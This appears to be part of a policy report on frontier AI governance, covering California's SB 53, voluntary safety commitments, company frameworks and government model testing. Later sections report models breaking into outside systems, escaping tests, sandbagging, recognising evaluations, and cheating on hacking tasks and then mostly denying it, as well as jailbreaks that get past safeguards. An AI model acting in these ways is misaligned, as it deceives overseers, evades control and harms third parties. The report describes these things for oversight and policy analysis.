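| Penalties | After harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations; injunctions and damages also available | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first serious violation and $300 million for the next. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a company would have to commit 100 violations to risk a total of $100 million. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention developers with revenue below $500 million, although they too must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

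### A better law or a weaker one

The move from SB 1047 to SB 53 can be read as evidence that institutions were adapting. SB 1047 contained duties that nobody was sure how to meet. The governor vetoed it, asked experts what the evidence supported, and later signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed outright. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not mislead the public about it. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

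In the less favorable account, California replaced duties to be safe with duties to describe safety measures. Most clearly, SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. SB 53 mentions in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but imposes no general duty to do so.

The narrower SB 53 did no better in the legislature than SB 1047. The Senate passed the final SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records 29 votes to 8 for the final SB 53. The governor's signature was harder to get, so legislators had good reason to guess what he would accept.

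Whether this was regulatory capture depends on what was cut from the rules. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a public-interest baseline, and the working group's report is a fair one. If Li's involvement biased the report, it was probably towards light rules, which would make any retreat from its recommendations stronger evidence of capture.

The case that compromise weakened the rules is strongest on audits. The Assembly committee noted that the audit requirement had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation, and it described the cuts as a response to opponents, who were mostly trade associations. The bill had already allowed for the reasonable objection that few firms could audit a frontier developer in 2025 by delaying audits until 2030. Removing contractors from the whistleblower protections also fits badly with independent evaluation, because it excluded the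 outsiders a company hires to test its models.

Raising the revenue threshold went against the report's advice and relieved some companies of duties, but it is weak evidence of capture because the main lobbyists disliked it. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited the report's advice and complained that the bill ignored risky models from small companies. They still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it again.

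The public documents also do not establish who demanded each concession. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), but Newsom may have been passing on companies' demands or acting on concerns of his own.

Fortune (2025) reported that Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of intimidation. Encode's Nathan Calvin said OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about the bill while it was pending. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". The episode is evidence that OpenAI was prepared to fight its critics hard,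 but it does not connect the company to any particular cut.

People have also moved between policy and industry. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and the SB 1047 critic Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, according to notes in the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Both moves came after SB 53 passed, so they don't prove that industry influenced its text. The same notes list a researcher who went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, so the state can compete for such people at least occasionally.

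Dropping the audit requirement was probably weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The case for strong capture is poor, because California would have known less about frontier developers without the law, and OpenAI and several trade associations fought even the narrow version. The veto is harder to classify. Newsom's stated reasons do not explain it well, but he had heard objections from scholars and members of his own party as well as from companies, and a governor can sincerely prefer a lighter rule.

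Events soon made the concessions look less necessary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law it had opposed. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI may have learned something from its models' attack on Hugging Face, or it may have wanted to shape a change it expected anyway. Either way, its opposition in 2025 was a poor guide to what rules it could accept.

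### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and its most visible result is the frameworks companies have published. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The law specifies which topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for the precautions in it, so publication alone is little evidence of safety.

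Incident reports are much harder to assess. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. During 2026, outsiders could not tell from official reports how many incidents companies had reported, if any. The state did say that the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

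The public disputes over compliance came from the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

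A second, simpler complaint in September concerned OpenAI's risk tiers. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's new framework committed it to placing each model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The documents for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

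OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. This defence is plausible for cyberattacks, which the older policy covers. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, so the defence is much less convincing for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy leaves out.

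The dispute supports both views of SB 53. A small nonprofit could compare a company's promise with its published results, which is how a disclosure law is meant to work. But if OpenAI is in trouble, it is because it promised tiers. A company with a vaguer framework would have had less to violate, so the law gives OpenAI's rivals a reason to write vague frameworks. Under SB 1047, a court could have treated such vagueness as evidence of insufficient care.

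Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot take its complaint to court. Asked about the February allegation, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta had also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He needs such people to judge whether a company's technical excuse is valid.

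Attorney General Bonta's largest action against a frontier developer so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, and his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models that it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its safeguards.

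The heading of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still matter in the case, but the complaint relies mainly on general laws much older than frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as evidence that ordinary law reaches further than its critics assume. Bonta wants a court order as well as penalties, but SB 53 provides only fines for a developer's safety failures. SB 1047 would have let him seek an injunction directly.

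### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York, like Illinois, now has a framework similar to SB 53, but its RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. As in California, the compromise removed most of the penalties, leaving maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an oversight office within its financial regulator, similar to the one Wiener had given up in August 2024. The law takes effect in January 2027.

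## Whether voluntary promises were kept

Several companies had safety frameworks before California required them, because they had promised governments to write them. Until the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, governments had obtained mostly promises like these from the developers of the most capable models. Companies made one set of promises to the White House in 2023 and another at the Seoul summit in 2024.

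### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company made the same eight promises:

- test models for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, using both staff and outside experts (a practice called red-teaming);
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
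- protect proprietary and unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
- report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about the technology.

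The White House set no deadlines. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July promises applied only to models beyond the industry frontier, so they did not cover a new model that was slightly weaker. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 repeated the substance of these promises and added a new one. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and describe how the company would stay below it. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precaution could keep the risks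 below that point. They could change their approach later, but had to publicly explain why.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the first set of commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not journalism or leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

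Wang and colleagues found that the average company satisfied 52% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30, or 83%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies.

Stability AI, which makes image generators, shows how the scoring worked.

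| Commitment | Average, all companies | Stability AI | What decided Stability AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 1 of 3 | It took part in a public red-teaming challenge, but did not describe its internal tests separately |
| Information sharing | 50% | 2 of 4 | It joined a US government consortium and promised to share information on child abuse material |
| Weight security | 17% | 0 of 3 | No public evidence |
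| Reports by outsiders | 34% | 0 of 2 | No public evidence |
| Watermarking | 92% | 3 of 4 | It labelled images but not audio |
| Public reporting | 64% | 4 of 7 | It described abilities, limits and uses, but published no safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 1 of 4 | It worked with child-protection groups |
| Society's challenges | 35% | 0 of 3 | Its one training programme lasted six weeks, which the researchers thought too little |

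Stability AI scored 11 out of 30 points, or 37%. Scale AI, which prepares data and builds military software, also scored 11, but four of those points were for watermarking. The researchers gave it full marks there by default because its main product generated neither sound nor images. Without those four indicators, Scale AI would have scored 7 out of 26, or 27%. Default marks are the main reason the watermarking average is as high as 92%, although the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%.

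### What a zero means

The study's main weakness is that it measures only what companies disclosed. A company that guarded its model weights carefully but told nobody would score zero for security, the same as a company that left them unprotected. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, but this does not show that all eleven lacked security.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies by what they disclose, because the companies made these promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust, and had often praised transparency. They accept that too much openness about security could help thieves. But at least one company had met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more at little risk.

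The scores are good evidence of whether the public can hold companies to their word, but a poor guide to how safe the weights were. Some of the zeros are especially hard to interpret because the promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, and Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of the scored models. These companies may have had other weights to protect, but a zero is not evidence that they protected them badly.

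The method can also be too generous. Every company got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got its point on protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers credited any constructive step because the White House had never said what would count as enough.

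Even a perfect score would not show that the promises had changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, stating what they did for each part of it and what they would have done without it. Anthropic came closest to this, as it already had a web page that matched its promises to its actions.

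### Who published a framework by February 2025

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or did not. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean company Naver had frameworks well before the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42 published theirs in the last days before the summit or as it opened. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but published it in August 2025, about three months late.

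Nine of the original 16 signatories therefore published on time, and one published late. Four more companies joined after Seoul, and two of them, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic, have published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of 20 signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones, which matches the count if IBM and Samsung are added to the six.

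Nearly all the companies most likely to train the most dangerous models published what they had promised, which supports the case for voluntary promises. Of the companies that missed the deadline, Inflection and IBM were not competing to build the most advanced models in 2025. But Mistral and Zhipu were serious developers, and they faced no consequences.

### Models that came out before their reports

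Companies that generally kept a promise could also miss it when they were in a hurry. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the best models in the world, in March 2025, but published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google called the March version experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was keeping them.

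In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that none was needed because the model was not a frontier model. This defence is fairly consistent with the wording of the July 2023 White House commitments, since OpenAI had stronger models by then. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short document on testing and safeguards, until August. xAI had never made the White House commitments, and the Seoul commitments call for companies to report publicly on their models but do not clearly require a report with each release.

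Google's case is the most serious of the three. The public used a leading model for weeks before outsiders could read how Google had tested it, and calling a release experimental does not make it less risky for its users. The cases show how easily a company can find an exception in a loosely worded promise, though none of them proves that a model was unsafe.

### Frameworks that changed

The companies have often revised their frameworks, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. Anthropic kept a demanding promise in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. Earlier that month, however, it had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to stop some employees with privileged access from stealing the model's weights. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation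 to the dangers it tests for and began to address models that might resist being shut down.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked most closely. It also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Manipulation returned as a category in the framework OpenAI published in May 2026, which it wrote with legal requirements in mind. The EU's Code requires work on harmful manipulation, so a binding rule seems to have restored what OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary policy.

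The biggest retreat was from promises to pause. Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a much more conditional pledge, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause.

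Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a description of a race. Critics of voluntary promises had expected exactly this argument, because a company most wants to be released from a promise to stop when rivals are close behind, which is also when the promise is worth most. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why, so a public explanation fulfills part of them. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remained intolerable made no exception for competitors' actions.

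### How independent graders rate the frameworks

A company can publish a safety framework without putting much in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

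Those scores are very low, but the standard is demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and the researchers work at SaferAI, whose own proposal for AI risk management supplied the benchmark. Their comparison among the companies is more persuasive. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by making promises that a competitor had already made.

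Stelling and colleagues also explain why the frameworks are hard to enforce. Companies say they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them breaking a commitment. The researchers also found commitments that had been weakened with no clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change was sensible.

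The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. A panel of reviewers graded nine companies on their frameworks, among other things:

| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
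| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ since the previous winter, and Meta's had risen from D. The institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI, so a reader sympathetic to the companies might raise each grade a little. The ranking is harder to dismiss, because Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first. Mistral's F is awkward for the EU because Mistral signed the whole Code of Practice, including the safety chapter.

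OpenAI's 83% on the White House promises is consistent with its C in the index. Wang and colleagues measured whether a company had done roughly what it promised, while the index's graders later judged whether its promises and practices were good enough. A company that promised little, or made vague promises, can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### From promises to law

The best defence of voluntary promises is that they were fast. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas the first binding duties for general-purpose models took effect in Europe two years later. During that time companies tried out methods of testing and reporting, and legislators could see which were practical. Hardly any safety frameworks existed in 2023, so few officials could have written a detailed legal duty to maintain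 one.

Some of the promises then became law. SB 53 and the EU's Code now require safety frameworks from the leading developers they cover. The White House promises were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and early supporters of the Seoul commitments also expected regulation to follow. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. On this account, governance adapted in the ordinary way.

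The defence works for California and the EU, but it is much weaker for the US federal government, which collected promises in 2023, passed no law to replace them, and collected promises again in 2026.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, President Trump and six companies agreed on new commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both earlier sets of promises, did not join. The six companies committed to internal controls on models' capabilities and behaviour, a team to oversee them, outside audits, and a board committee to review the results.

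Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." He continues to oppose federal legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. These controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White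 House (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises in some ways. Its promises have dates, and if a company names its auditor, anyone can check whether it has hired one. The accord also applies to a small group of companies, most of which build frontier models, whereas the Biden administration asked a data-preparation company and a phone maker for the same promises as OpenAI. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord also sets no deadline for publishing their findings, so it repeats the fault that Wang and colleagues thought most important, that the public could not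 verify what companies had done.

A company that misses a deadline breaks no law and owes no fine. It might get bad publicity or lose the goodwill of an administration that buys AI and makes many decisions affecting the industry's future. It could also face stricter rules, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. That threat may be enough to get six auditors hired by December 31, but it is less likely to make a company give its auditor enough time and access to find something embarrassing.

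California's legislators dropped the audits that SB 53 would have required from 2030. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in the accord to hire auditors within four weeks. Hiring an auditor is much easier than completing a good audit, but the promise makes it harder to argue that requiring audits from 2030 was too demanding. California may still be able to enforce part of what the federal government cannot, because SB 53 allows fines when a large developer breaks its own published framework. If a company wrote the accord's audits into that framework, they would become legally binding.

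## Whether governments can test the models themselves

The auditors in the White House accord will work for the companies they audit, so a government that wants an independent view of a model needs its own testers. American car safety already works this way. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, points out that federal researchers crash cars carrying dummies into walls, publish the results and use them to set safety standards. Britain and the United States have both set up bodies that test AI models, but neither body can stop a company from releasing a model.

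### How the two institutes began

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By February 2024, AISI had recruited research leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and had begun testing unreleased models. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its progress reports. It also gave away its testing software, Inspect, so that anyone could run similar tests.

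AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator, and it tests models because companies agree to let it.

The American institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and staff.

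The American body receives $10 million a year. ABC News puts that at about an eighth of the British budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. This is strange, since most of the leading developers are American. But the American body can borrow experts from the rest of the government. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with hacking tests, and that specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a standing taskforce that also includes the defence and energy departments.

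### How a test before release works

A test begins with an agreement that a company is free to refuse. The company then gives the institute access to a nearly finished model for a limited time. The technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) sets out what the testers did next:

1. They ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results for problems that might be holding the model back.
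2. They adjusted their instructions and software to fix those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote a report.

The practice runs matter because a model that fails only because it misunderstood the instructions will look safer than it is. Testers have little time to find such problems compared with users, who have months. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover better ways to draw out the model's abilities and get around its safeguards.

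The institutes test a model in four ways. They ask it questions, set it tasks that involve software tools, have scientists watch it work, and try to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. For the tasks with tools, the testers' software sends the model a task, a description of the tools and a record of its steps so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next step, until the model finishes or runs out of time. If a user could easily check whether an attempt at a task had worked, the testers often allow several attempts and count one success as a pass, since a hacker needs to get in only once.

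Governments can get more access to a model than customers do. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests hacking ability on the open internet with some of the model's safety filters switched off. This lets it measure what the model can do, including what the filters would normally block.

The companies see the results before the public does. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, but did not publish them until 19 November. The results for OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after the model's release. The British institute withheld its biology results in both cases. The technical report on Claude warns readers not to treat its results as an indication of whether the model is safe or appropriate to release, and the company alone decides whether to release it.

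### What the tests of Claude and o1 found

The main results come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's similar report on o1. For each model, the second figure is the score of the best comparison model.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
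| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving another AI model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In biology, Claude scored well below human experts on most of the American institute's questions, but sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software.

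Many of the gaps in the table mean little. Claude solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. The institutes measure uncertainty by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes out of 40, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The o1 result is more informative because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

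The scores also depend on how the institutes ran the tests. In November, the highest score they published for apprentice-level hacking was 36%. In December, the best comparison model scored 46%, although all the comparison models had appeared in the November report. The jump is probably due to changes in method or in which models took which test. Such variation makes a single score a poor basis for a legal threshold.

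The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers built workarounds, but said that a version without these faults might do better on many of the tests. A company could therefore release a more capable model than the one the government had examined.

The most worrying finding was that publicly known tricks usually got Claude to answer requests it should have refused. The British testers could also routinely get past its safeguards. Anthropic released the model after receiving these findings, though an aircraft that failed a safety test so clearly might not be allowed to fly. The institutes pointed out that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse.

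### Two years of results in one report

At first, AISI shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a general account based on tests of more than 30 models.

| Ability | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
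| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards copying itself onto other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people who have PhDs | 40% worse (2022) | Up to 60% better |

The biology figures compare models with experts, who answered 38% of the questions correctly, so a model that did 60% better got about 61% right. In a separate experiment that comes closer to measuring danger, people without scientific training wrote plans for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan. The self-replication result is easier to overstate, because the tasks were simplified and models still struggled with the later steps.

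AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, though some had become much harder to beat. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Protection depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put in, and more capable models were not reliably better protected. Models whose weights anyone can download had the weakest protection.

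By the end of October 2026, AISI had not published a second edition, but it had updated many of these findings in separate posts. The 2025 report estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting a doubling "every few months". In 2025, models still struggled with multi-step simulated attacks, but the following spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations. AISI had also developed an automated attack that defeated the best-protected systems.

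### What a test can miss

A model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found in 2025 that some models could do this when told to, and that its methods for catching them became less reliable on harder tasks. It had not yet seen a model do so unprompted. But models can sometimes tell a test from real use. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

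Models can also score too high by cheating. In 2026, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Because cheating makes a model look more capable and sandbagging makes it look less capable, testers cannot correct for both with a safety margin in one direction, and someone has to read what the model did.

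Test results also depend on how much the tester can spend on computing power. AISI found that models solved harder tasks when it let them use more of it. A developer or a rich criminal may be able to spend more than a government tester, so a test on a small budget may understate the danger.

Tests can themselves cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. Open internet access and weakened filters had made the test realistic but also dangerous. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published a report a week later.

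A test just before release comes too late to catch some risks. Models have broken out of companies' own tests during development, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says risks are now emerging at that stage. To catch them, governments would need access to models while companies are still building them.

### The American institute's new mission

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but said the centre would still keep AI systems secure, MeriTalk reported. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

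In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit the administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The centre's mission has changed, however, along with its name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given include hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control. It is also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"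 by foreign governments. Representing the industry abroad will make it harder for the centre to publish bad news about the industry in the US.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was director for four days before officials reportedly pushed him out (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

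Other agencies have taken on part of its role. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order asks companies to submit new models for review but does not require them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

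A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public learns. A good argument for some secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help others do the same. But Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supports the NSA's involvement, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

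The pause was only partial. The centre later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July it worked with AISI to assess Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which they found trailed the leading American models. If this pattern continues, the American government will publish its assessments of Chinese models but not of the models most Americans use.

ABC News, citing two former officials, reported in November that the centre's staff had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. Because the centre began under an executive order and depends on the Commerce Department, an administration can redirect it without a vote in Congress.

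### Europe's wait for Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is a useful case for comparing expertise and legal power as ways for governments to get access to models. AISI had published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview by late April 2026. The EU, which had a binding law on such models, sought access for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

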